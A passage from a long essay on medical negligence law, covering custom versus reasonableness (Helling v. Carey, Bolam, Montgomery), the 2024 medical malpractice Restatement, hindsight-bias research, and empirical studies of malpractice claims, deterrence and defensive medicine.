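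Judge Learned Hand agreed with them. A good enough radio cost little and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Only one towing company supplied radios to its tugs, and the others relied on whatever their crews brought. Hand said that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new device. He concluded that courts must have the final say on what is required, because there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand did not need to go this far to decide the case, because the trade had no settled custom of sailing without radios, and the trial judge had thought that almost all coastal tugs carried them.

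*Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes and Master*, which Browne-Wilkinson also cited in *Bolitho*, is a clearer example of a court condemning a nearly universal practice. Almost every law firm in Hong Kong normally completed a mortgage by handing the lender's money to the borrower's solicitor, who promised to send the signed documents later. A dishonest solicitor took the money and disappeared, and the lender sued its own solicitors for paying him. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, held them negligent even though they had followed the usual practice, because the risk was obvious and they could have guarded against it. *The Bolam Test Lives On* points out that judges, being lawyers, feel more able to criticise conveyancing than medicine.

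Judges were equally confident in assessing common practice on ferries. On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The master, Captain David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge, and company orders allowed him to assume that all was well unless told otherwise. Two years earlier, the captain of a sister ship had asked for indicator lights for the doors, and managers had responded with sarcasm. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster.

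A formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen suspended Lewry's certificate for a year. Lewry appealed, citing evidence that other masters also sailed without checking that the doors were shut. The Divisional Court dismissed his appeal in December 1987 because it thought the evidence showed widespread complacency, not ordinary care. But similar evidence helped the defence when prosecutors charged the ferry company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The prosecution had to prove that the risk was obvious, and experienced masters testified that it had not occurred to them. In 1990 Mr Justice Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the most senior defendants. A whole trade may overlook a danger because it is careless or because the danger is hard to see.

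### Helling v. Carey and the ten-dollar test

The best-known attempt to hold doctors liable even though they had followed common practice, as a court had done with tugboat owners, came from Washington State. Barbara Helling had consulted two ophthalmologists, Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin, since 1959, first about short-sightedness and later about irritation that they blamed on her contact lenses. In 1968, when she was 32, they measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. By then she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision and most of her central vision. Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it. The jury found for the doctors.

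In *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the state's supreme court reversed the verdict, ruled that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, and ordered a new trial only on the amount of damages. The court called the pressure test simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and quoted *The T. J. Hooper*. It held that the rare young patient with glaucoma was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought that doctors who had followed their profession's standard did not deserve blame. He would have preferred strict liability, under which they would pay without being found negligent.

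Hand had by then supplied a way to check such a decision. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

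The court put the chance of a case in a young patient at 1 in 25,000 but gave no price for the pressure test. If the test cost 10 dollars, the doctors had to test only if the loss of a patient's sight was worth more than 250,000 dollars. That is also the average cost of finding one case, because a doctor would have to test 25,000 young patients on average to find one.

A jury might well value a young woman's sight at a million dollars, which makes the expected loss 40 dollars per patient. A 10-dollar test would then be well worth giving if it found every case and treatment always worked. However, a single pressure reading misses many people with glaucoma, and treatment slows the disease without always stopping it. If the test finds half of the cases and treatment saves the sight of half of those patients, the test avoids only a quarter of the expected loss, or 10 dollars. Some healthy patients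 will also have a high reading. If 2 per cent of those tested need a 50-dollar follow-up examination for this reason, the cost rises by one dollar per patient, to 11 dollars, which is more than the loss avoided.

None of these added figures came from the case, and a slightly better test or a higher value placed on sight would reverse the result again. The calculation mainly shows that the answer was close and depended on facts the court had not examined. Repeated testing would also cost more for each case found, since the first round would have found most existing cases.

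Helling had a much stronger argument, which the court did not need for its broad ruling. She was not an average patient under 40, because she had kept coming back with complaints about her eyes. If those complaints had raised her chance of having glaucoma to 1 in 1,000, then on the same assumptions an $11 test would have avoided an expected loss of $250. Requiring the test for patients like her would have been easier to defend than requiring it for everyone under 40.

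The reaction to *Helling* was mostly hostile. In 1975 Washington's legislature passed a statute requiring courts to compare doctors with others in the profession, and its supporters meant it to overturn the decision. But the statute referred to the skill other practitioners possessed, not the care they practised. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's supreme court decided that the rule in *Helling* had survived. Courts elsewhere rarely followed it. According to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, which covers New Jersey health law, no reported decision in that state had cited it. Medical evidence has not supported the *Helling* court's confidence either. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against glaucoma screening, even for adults aged 40 and over without symptoms.

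### Telling patients about risks

Courts have been much more willing to overrule the profession on what doctors tell their patients. In *Rogers v Whitaker*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1992, the surgeon Christopher Rogers advised Maree Whitaker, who was almost blind in one eye, to have it operated on. She asked him persistently about possible complications and was anxious about her good eye. He did not mention the risk, about 1 in 14,000, of sympathetic ophthalmia, a reaction in which surgery on one eye damages the other. She developed it and became almost totally blind.

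Some reputable surgeons would not have warned her either, and under the Bolam test this might have been enough to clear Rogers. The High Court refused to apply the test to warnings. Doctors have special knowledge about which treatment is appropriate, but a patient who knows about a risk needs no medical training to decide whether it is worth taking. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

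The risk to Whitaker was about as small as the risk that a young patient had glaucoma in *Helling*, but the precaution took much less work. Rogers had only to answer her question, while the ophthalmologists would have had to test thousands of healthy people. This makes the Australian decision much easier to justify under Hand's formula, although listing many remote risks can take up time and frighten patients away from treatment they need.

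English law changed more slowly. In *Sidaway* (1985) the House of Lords largely left disclosure to professional judgement, and Browne-Wilkinson expressly left the subject out of his ruling in *Bolitho*. The change came in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician knew there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, but did not tell her. The risk of serious injury to the baby was much smaller, and the obstetrician thought most women would ask for a caesarean if they knew. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts rejected the claim because responsible obstetricians would also have said nothing. The UK Supreme Court allowed Montgomery's appeal and required doctors to take reasonable care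 to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternative treatments.

This left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned Neil McCulloch, who died in 2012 after fluid built up around his heart. His cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and she thought there was no good reason to prescribe them. His family argued that she should have let him choose. The Supreme Court held that the Bolam test determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If a doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports her, she must tell the patient about the material risks of those four but need not discuss the other six. So the profession still decides which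 options a doctor must discuss, while the patient's needs determine what she must explain about them.

### The American Restatement of 2024

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often cite but do not have to follow. The institute approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice on 21 May 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). Section 5 defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. These circumstances include the state of medical knowledge, the resources available to the doctor, and any differences in standards between groups of providers.

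Section 5 judges doctors by what their peers regard as competent, not by what those peers usually do. Suppose most doctors in busy clinics skip a hand wash between patients, although nearly all of them agree that they should not. Under the custom rule, a doctor who infects a patient could defend himself by proving that the others skip it too. Under section 5, his colleagues' opinion would count against him. But section 5 would not have helped Helling, because her doctors' peers sincerely thought it was competent not to test. The institute's commentary describes *Helling* as anomalous and widely criticised. Under section 5, therefore, jurors can find a doctor negligent for following a common practice that the profession regards as incompetent, but they have no general power to substitute their own judgement for the profession's.

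Peters, who advised the drafters, says they struggled to say how much custom should still matter. An early draft presumed that custom set the standard. He expected doctors' lawyers to complain that the new definition went too far, but the strongest opposition came from the patients' side, which thought custom still had too much weight. The drafters removed the presumption in January 2024 but kept comments that prevailing practice is usually competent and often a useful benchmark. Peters would have accepted a simpler "reasonable physician" standard, but he thinks the drafters feared it would let juries invent medical norms.

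Under Section 6, a patient normally needs a qualified expert to prove a breach of the standard, unless the mistake is a matter of common knowledge, the doctor has admitted it, or the injury is of a kind that ordinarily points to negligence. Proof that a doctor followed an authoritative clinical guideline is enough to support a finding that he met the standard, though the jury may still find otherwise. A patient, however, cannot use a guideline to establish a breach. In the Pennsylvania mammogram case, the doctor could have relied on his college's advice in his defense, but the patient could not have used the American Cancer Society's to prove a breach. This rule protects doctors who have good reasons to depart from a guideline and reduces the pressure to treat every patient according to one. It also makes guidelines less useful to patients whose doctors were plainly careless in ignoring them.

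Many states had moved away from custom before the institute did. In a review published in 2000, Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more that had adopted a reasonable-physician standard, together about 40 per cent of the total. A later memorandum by another adviser to the project found that most states' model jury instructions use similar language. An exact count is difficult because courts within one state often contradict each other. Some of the states Peters counted have since returned to the language of custom, though he maintains that none of them treats custom as conclusive.

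Courts have been slow to take up the new text. The Healthcare Perspectives Blog found no reported opinion that had examined it by early 2025. On 31 March 2026 the US Supreme Court cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a free-speech challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. According to Hunter's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026), on the American Law Institute's blog, the majority cited section 11, on patients who agree to non-standard care, and Justice Jackson quoted section 5 in her dissent. Neither opinion decided a malpractice claim, and malpractice is mostly a matter of state law. As of July 2026, Hunter's post was the only one on that blog about a court decision on this Restatement. The blog may have missed a lower court's decision, but it would probably have reported a state supreme court's adoption of section 5. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard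 for Medical Malpractice*, expected many courts to go on relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

### How much deference professions deserve

The usual case for deferring to doctors' customary practice rests on the limits of what lay jurors can judge and on trust that doctors put their patients first when they develop their methods. Custom also gives doctors a benchmark that existed before the injury, which protects them from hindsight. Only the argument from trust separates doctors from other skilled people. In *Rossell v. Volkswagen* (1985), Arizona's supreme court explained that the law lets doctors set their own standard because it expects them to care more about the public than about profit. The court would not extend the same trust to car designers, whose employers have to sell cars. On this reasoning, difficult work alone doesn't entitle an industry to a profession's privileges.

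Peters thinks medicine no longer deserves that trust either. Surgeons earn more when they operate, and some employers press doctors to see more patients or avoid expensive referrals. Physicians who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order far more tests from it than those who do not. Good practices also spread slowly. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. The profession can also be confidently wrong for a long time. Peters cites the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer. Its supporters obstructed clinical trials for decades, and it turned out to be no better than less drastic surgery.

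These examples are strong evidence that custom can be bad, but weaker evidence that courts would have done better. A mid-twentieth-century judge who wanted to condemn the radical mastectomy would have had little evidence to rely on, because surgeons had blocked the trials that could have proved it unnecessary. Courts are in a much better position when practitioners have ignored reliable evidence, as with diabetes testing, or when nobody can explain why the profession omits a cheap precaution.

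Critics in Britain have worried most about how far the Bolam test spread. Harvey Teff argued in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* in 1998 that courts deferred too much to doctors, including on questions that were really ethical. The House of Lords, for example, had used the test to consider whether doctors could lawfully sterilise a woman with a severe mental disability who could not consent. Medical training does not qualify anyone to decide that question alone. *Montgomery* has since answered this criticism for the disclosure of risks. For treatment, the cases Mulheron collects suggest that judges can examine medical reasoning without practising medicine, since other doctors had usually told them about the precaution the defendant omitted.

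There is better evidence about jurors than about judges. Peters reviewed studies that compared jury verdicts in malpractice cases with independent doctors' ratings of the claims. Doctors won about half of the trials that the reviewers thought they should lose, and 70 to 80 per cent of those rated as toss-ups. Patients won only 10 to 20 per cent of the cases that the reviewers considered weak. Physician reviewers disagree with each other more often, in about 25 to 30 per cent of cases. So there is little sign that jurors are eager to condemn doctors, and if anything they are too lenient. Peters infers that they can be trusted to question custom. But clear cases tend to settle, so trials are an unusual sample, and many of these jurors were probably told to follow custom. The studies can't show how they would have treated a practice that the whole profession accepted if the judge had told them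 they were free to reject it.

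## Judging a decision by what was known when it was made

A court has to judge the defendant by the knowledge of the time, whatever it thinks of common practice. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) notes that the law of many nations lets a court consider only what the defendant could reasonably have known when he acted. A leading English example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the case of the contaminated anaesthetic. McNair, who had tried the case in 1953, quoted the decision to Bolam's jury.

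### The invisible cracks

On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. A visiting anaesthetist, Dr Graham, gave each a spinal injection of nupercaine, and both men remained paralysed from the waist down. The drug came in sealed glass ampoules whose outsides were not sterile, so a needle could pick up germs as the anaesthetist filled the syringe. Graham's senior colleague, Dr Pooler, had therefore begun keeping the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant that destroys nerves, and Graham did the same. He knew that phenol could seep through a crack, and he examined every ampoule before using it. McNair found that phenol had entered these two through cracks too fine for an ordinary inspection to detect.

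Dyeing the phenol a deep colour, as some hospitals did, would have revealed the leak. Lord Justice Somervell observed that Graham could have arranged this with one sentence to a nurse. Under Hand's formula, almost any known risk of paralysis would have justified such an easy precaution, so the case depended on whether Graham should have known of the risk.

The court could answer that question because the evidence showed when the danger became known. Medical witnesses testified that most competent anaesthetists did not know about invisible cracks in 1947. The British profession first learned of them from a textbook that Professor Macintosh published in 1951. American publications had mentioned colouring the liquid, but the only British paper found on the method did not mention deep colouring, and Graham had never heard of it. Denning warned that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with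 1954 spectacles", and the court cleared Graham and the hospital. He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the 1951 warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

Few cases have such a clear turning point. More often everyone knew an accident was possible, and the court has to decide how likely it should have seemed to someone who didn't know it would happen. Psychologists have found that people are bad at making this judgment.

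### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff published the first well-known experiment on it in 1975, which Rachlinski (2000) describes in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*. Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. Four groups each heard that a different ending had happened, then estimated how likely they would have thought each ending if they hadn't been told. A fifth group made the estimates without hearing any ending. Students who had heard an ending gave it a higher probability than the others did. According to Rachlinski, people who hear that the British won conclude that weapons and training matter most in such wars, and they can't set this conclusion aside because they don't notice they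 have drawn it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the same effect in a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard it at a trial, after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

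At the meeting, 6 of 25 students (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (58 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one. Another 25 students heard the trial with an added warning about hindsight, and 14 of them (56 per cent) held the city liable. With groups this small, the true gap between the meeting and the trials could plausibly be between about 10 and 55 percentage points. The students also decided alone, and nobody told them that the claimant had to prove the case. That instruction would probably have helped the city.

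The students at the meeting seem to have read the evidence better. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, about 8 per cent, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood like the one described at the trial would also have required ice or a loose boat to get stuck. The annual chance of such a flood was probably below 10 per cent, though a careful person could have disagreed.

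Knowing the outcome can bias expert witnesses too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient came to some harm, so the study measured only the effect of severity. Permanent injuries lead to the largest claims, so the bias may be strongest where the most money is at stake.

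Part of this is a separate error called outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment by Baron and Hershey (1988) in which everyone learned beforehand that 8 per cent of patients die from a certain heart operation. People still rated the surgeon's decision to operate more favourably if the patient lived. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but the outcomes affected theirs anyway.

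### How solid the evidence is

By 2000 psychologists had run nearly 130 experiments on hindsight bias, and Rachlinski wrote that every published test had found it. Journals may be less willing to publish studies that find no effect, so the published record probably overstates how consistently the bias appears. The effect is also modest in many settings. Peters cites Rachlinski's estimate that hindsight raises the perceived probability of an event by 15 per cent. The drawbridge result has held up in other negligence studies, including ones from 1998 and 2021 that Bigus and Georgiou cite.

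Knowing the outcome does not always sway physicians' judgment. In the Iowa survey of family physicians, changing the patient's outcome in the case summaries had little effect on the share who would have referred the patient, while changing the symptoms had a large effect. The Iowa physicians said what they would have done themselves, whereas Caplan's reviewers graded someone else's work. This may explain the difference in results, and if so, it is another reason for courts to use surveys.

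The evidence on hindsight bias in judges is mixed. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, which Leslie (2019) cites, Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found that federal magistrate judges who knew the outcome of an appeal were more likely to say they would have predicted it. Kip Viscusi reported in 1998 that judges were less susceptible to the bias than jurors.

A deeper objection is that learning from an outcome can be rational. In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) accepts that hindsight bias probably affects decisions, but argues that legal scholars have failed to separate it from the sensible use of outcomes as evidence. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is either 2 per cent or 14 per cent, and considers the two figures equally likely. The average is 8 per cent, so the operator is not worth hiring. Then the river floods in the first winter. A flood is seven times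 as likely if the higher figure is right, so the juror should now favour that figure by seven to one, which raises the average to 12.5 per cent.

The juror has reasoned correctly about the river but can't simply judge the city by the new figure, because the city had to decide before the flood. If the city had only the evidence that the juror has, apart from the flood itself, 8 per cent was the right estimate. But if the city's engineers had studied the river for years and knew far more than the court, the flood is some evidence that they had reason to expect it. Outcomes are therefore most useful to a court when the defendant has information that the court can't see. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes judges' treatment of such evidence as scattershot.

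### Relying on norms fixed beforehand

Rachlinski argued in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), and again in 2000, that courts adapted to hindsight bias before psychologists described it. No known method lets jurors judge as they would have in foresight, so the law often avoids asking them to. Courts keep evidence of later repairs from the jury, so if the city had hired an operator the following winter, the bakery's lawyers could not use this to prove negligence. Courts also do not let a case proceed when the only evidence of negligence is the bad result.

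When a court needs a standard for judging conduct, Rachlinski says, it often uses a norm that existed before the accident. Professional custom and safety regulations are both such norms. In company law, the business judgment rule goes further and protects directors whose decisions turn out badly, as long as they were well informed and had no conflict of interest. Knowing the outcome cannot change an earlier custom, just as learning of Bolam's hip injuries could not change how psychiatrists had practised in 1954. This is a better argument for relying on custom than trust in doctors, because it applies equally to people who work for profit.

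But a custom protects a defendant only if it exists and someone can prove it. Graham had little custom to rely on, since the immersion method was fairly new and hospitals used it in different ways. He won because the court could establish what anaesthetists knew at the time. Anyone who uses a new technique is in a similar position. Even an established custom may have left no written record, and experts then have to remember what their colleagues did years earlier. Those experts usually know how the patient fared, and Caplan's results suggest that this could affect their testimony. A protocol written before the accident is much more reliable evidence than their recollections.

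Trust law shows how easily a standard based on practice can fail. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), the highest court of Massachusetts told trustees to invest as prudent men manage their own affairs. This should have let trustees adopt better methods as other investors did. Instead, Rachlinski recounts, courts called investments speculative after they lost money, even when they were a small part of a varied portfolio. One court held a trustee liable for failing to foresee the 1929 stock market crash. Trustees kept to safe investments with low returns, and Rachlinski estimates that this delayed the use of modern portfolio theory in trust law by about three decades. He admits that some trustees in these cases had made odd choices, which may have made judges suspect self-dealing.

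Solomon, a legal scholar, has proposed that judges presume conduct to be careful or careless according to statutes, custom and the market. Peters opposed a rush to such rules in 1999. Jurors often distrust people who sue, and many injured people never reach court, so the system already favours defendants in some ways. Removing hindsight bias, which helps claimants, without removing the biases that help defendants could make verdicts less accurate overall. The trial data Peters later reviewed support him, since jurors driven by hindsight would have been less lenient towards doctors. But hindsight could still affect the settlements that end most claims.

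### Ways of reducing the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Earlier researchers had tried warnings, appeals to try harder and payment for accurate answers, without success. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge also asked student jurors to think of ways the events could have turned out differently. Findings of liability fell only from 58 to 56 per cent, although with about 25 students in each group the study could easily have missed a reduction of 20 points.

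Experimenters have partly reduced hindsight bias by having people write down reasons why something else might have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that would require jurors to do this, though Rachlinski later doubted that such exercises would suit a courtroom. Others have proposed requiring claimants to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probability. Rachlinski objects that this might correct too little or too much, since nobody knows how large the bias is in a given case.

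Splitting a trial keeps the worst details from jurors until they have decided on fault. In mock trials that Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens ran in 1990, defendants won more often when jurors decided liability before hearing about the damage, but the claimants who did win received more money. Jurors in the first stage still know that an accident has happened, so splitting the trial mainly removes the influence of its severity. Wexler and Schopp wanted to hide the outcome altogether in claims against psychiatrists whose patients later turned violent. That might remove the bias completely, but it's hard to see how a court could then explain to jurors why the case was being tried.

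Keeping the outcome from experts is easier. PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency, reports that radiologists read chest X-rays differently when they know what happened to the patient. It recommends an independent panel that examines the process of care without learning the result. The Iowa researchers came close to this when they ended their summary of the perforated ulcer case a few hours before the woman died. But a doctor who receives a single case from a lawyer will guess that it went wrong. Mixing it with similar cases that ended well would help but take more time and money. An expert must know the outcome to testify about causation, so a court would need a second expert or a fixed order of questions.

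### Disasters that have not happened yet

Calling the difference between the two groups of students a hindsight bias assumes that the earlier estimate was right. Peters points out that researchers had not tested this. Kamin and Rachlinski mention a possible foresight bias, in which people assume that what has not happened will not happen. The ferry masters who had never thought about sailing with open bow doors may have made this mistake.

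A long period without a flood can mislead even a careful person. Suppose the chance of a flood at the drawbridge is 1 per cent a year. The chance of 60 years without one is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the city's records would probably show no floods. This would not matter if a flood would cause only $1 million of damage, because an operator paid $100,000 a year would be worth hiring only if the chance were above 10 per cent. But if a flood would destroy $100 million of property, the operator would be worth hiring at any chance above 0.1 per cent. The expected loss would be $1 million a year, ten times the operator's wage, even if the city had no record of a flood.

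A negligence court can't correct this error before a flood, because a claimant must prove damage. Nobody can sue a city that leaves the bridge unattended through several winters without a flood. A judge asked for an order before the first flood would have to assess the risk in advance, like the students at the planning meeting, three-quarters of whom thought the operator unnecessary. After a flood, hindsight might push jurors closer to the true probability, but the property would already be lost. The verdict would also hold the city to an estimate that few people would have made beforehand.

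Courts can struggle to tell which error occurred. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) begins with a meeting on 31 March 2009, when six Italian scientists and a former official discussed the possibility of a major earthquake at L'Aquila. A major earthquake struck there six days later and killed more than 300 people. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court cleared the six scientists in 2014.

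Some professions guard against failures without trying to predict each one. Rachlinski notes that engineers often fail to foresee how complex systems will go wrong, yet buildings rarely fall down. Civil engineers estimate the support a building needs and then multiply it by a safety factor of three to eight. The extra strength helps whatever caused the mistake. A deep dye in Graham's phenol would have worked similarly, revealing a leak even though nobody in the hospital had thought of invisible cracks.

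## What judgments do to later practice

Denning's warning about phenol gave other hospitals a reason to change their practice before anyone sued them. Lawyers and economists call this effect deterrence. If a hospital had to pay for every careless injury, any precaution that passes Hand's test would save it money, because the precaution would cost less than the damages it avoided. But patients first have to notice their injuries and claim, and most careless injuries never lead to a claim. When patients do claim, courts and insurers have to recognise the careless injuries, someone has to pay, and the payment has to change what doctors do.

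### From injury to payment

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalised in New York in 1984. They judged that medical care had injured patients in 3.7 per cent of admissions and that negligence had caused just over a quarter of those injuries, or about one per hundred admissions. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the patients with statewide data on malpractice claims and found that 8 of 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that 1.53 per cent of patients with negligent injuries had claimed, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.2 per cent.

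Most of the 51 claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. Across the state there were an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or about one claim for every eight injuries. Because many of those claims were probably also about other events, the share of negligent injuries that led to a claim was likely smaller than one in eight.

The mismatch is much less certain than the low rate of claiming. Doctors reviewing New York records often disagreed about whether care had caused the harm, and hospital notes can leave out facts that a lawyer later discovers. Even at the top of the confidence interval for the claiming rate, about 97 of every 100 negligently injured patients did not claim.

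The system works better once a patient files a claim. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. A doctor in the relevant field spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and scored the evidence that a medical error had caused the injury. Patients received money in 73 per cent of the 889 claims where the reviewers found such an error, and in 28 per cent of the 515 where they found an injury but no error. Payment matched the reviewers' finding on error in about three-quarters of claims. The most common mistake, in 16 per cent of claims, was not paying a patient injured by an error.

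The reviewers could see from the files who had received money. This may have led them to find errors where insurers had paid, which would make the system look more accurate than it was. Reviewers also agreed about error much more often in some types of case than in others, with a kappa of 0.80 for surgical claims but only 0.42 for claims about missed or delayed diagnoses.

The two studies cover different places and years, but together they give a rough idea of how weak the financial incentive is. If 1.53 per cent of negligently injured patients claim and 73 per cent of those receive money, about 11 in every 1,000 negligent injuries lead to payment. Suppose a clinic could spend $1,000 on a precaution that would avoid $10,000 of expected harm. Hand's formula requires the precaution, but taking it would save the clinic only about $110 in damages. The incentive is probably stronger for the gravest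 injuries, since four-fifths of the claims in the 2006 study involved death or a significant or major disability.

Payment also came late, with the average claim closing five years after the injury and a third taking six years or more. For every dollar patients received, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and administration. Only 15 per cent of the claims ended in a verdict, so in most cases no court ruled on what the doctor should have done.

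### What doctors learn from being sued

Most American doctors carry malpractice insurance, so they seldom pay damages themselves. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31 per cent of physicians have been sued at some point in their careers, and that over 70 per cent of those suits ended without payment. Even when doctors win, they lose time and sleep, and their reputations may suffer. They therefore have good reason to fear lawsuits, but the fear will improve their work only if they believe that careful doctors get sued less.

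Sage and Underhill (2020) point out in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that doctors rarely base their views of liability on evidence. They rely on workplace rumours, their insurance premiums and their professional societies' lobbying, and they tend to know little about their own state's law. A doctor who thinks lawsuits are random has no reason to become more careful, though he may well order more tests or avoid risky patients.

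### Looking for safer care

Researchers have studied whether more liability leads to better care, mostly by using differences between American states, many of which have passed tort reforms that make malpractice claims harder to bring or worth less. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the 7 studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found one. In obstetrics, 9 studies found no association and 7 found limited evidence of one. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

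Sage and Underhill found the review convincing but thought its methods might have biased it towards finding no association. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract claims, so these figures go up when care gets worse. If lawsuits also make doctors more careful, the two effects could cancel out, so that a study would find no association even though the law was working. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem, but a subtle reform can't affect doctors who haven't heard of it.

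The newest review, by Courtemanche and Garuccio, reaches a similar conclusion. They examined over 100 pieces of evidence on tort reform and gave the most weight to studies that compare changes in states that passed a reform with changes in states that did not. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce the use of some treatments, such as stents and bypass surgery, without clearly harming patients. If patients do just as well with fewer procedures, some of those procedures were defensive medicine, care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

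Their tables are less reassuring about safety than this summary. Among the better-designed studies of these caps outside obstetrics, three found no effect on quality, two found fewer accidental deaths, and two found harm. One of the last two linked the caps to more deaths from medical or surgical complications, and the other to more non-fatal safety incidents. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a study may find no effect because its estimates are imprecise. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and its funding came from a hospital association whose members benefit from limits on lawsuits. The fairest reading is that caps have either small effects on safety or effects that these methods can't detect.

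### Patients who could not sue

Nearly all these studies compare more liability with less. The American military offered a rare chance to compare liability with none. Under the rules of the time, active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, while their families and military retirees could. Everyone could sue if a civilian hospital treated them under contract. (Since 2020 service members have been able to seek compensation from the Defense Department, though still not in court.)

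Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to separate the effect of the law from other differences between hospitals. Suppose soldiers' care cost 12 per cent less on a base than at a civilian hospital, while their families' care cost 7 per cent less. The families could sue in both places, so their 7 per cent would reflect differences between the hospitals. The remaining 5 points would be the effect of the soldiers' inability to sue. Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers had to use civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Because neither the soldiers nor their doctors had chosen the change, it was close to an experiment.

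Both methods showed that inpatient spending was about 5 per cent lower for patients who could not sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that the records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and that diagnostic testing was 22 per cent lower without the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the reduced care. They later studied births in the military system, where patients who could not sue had more caesareans, with no detectable effect on outcomes, so fear of lawsuits doesn't push doctors towards more treatment in every field.

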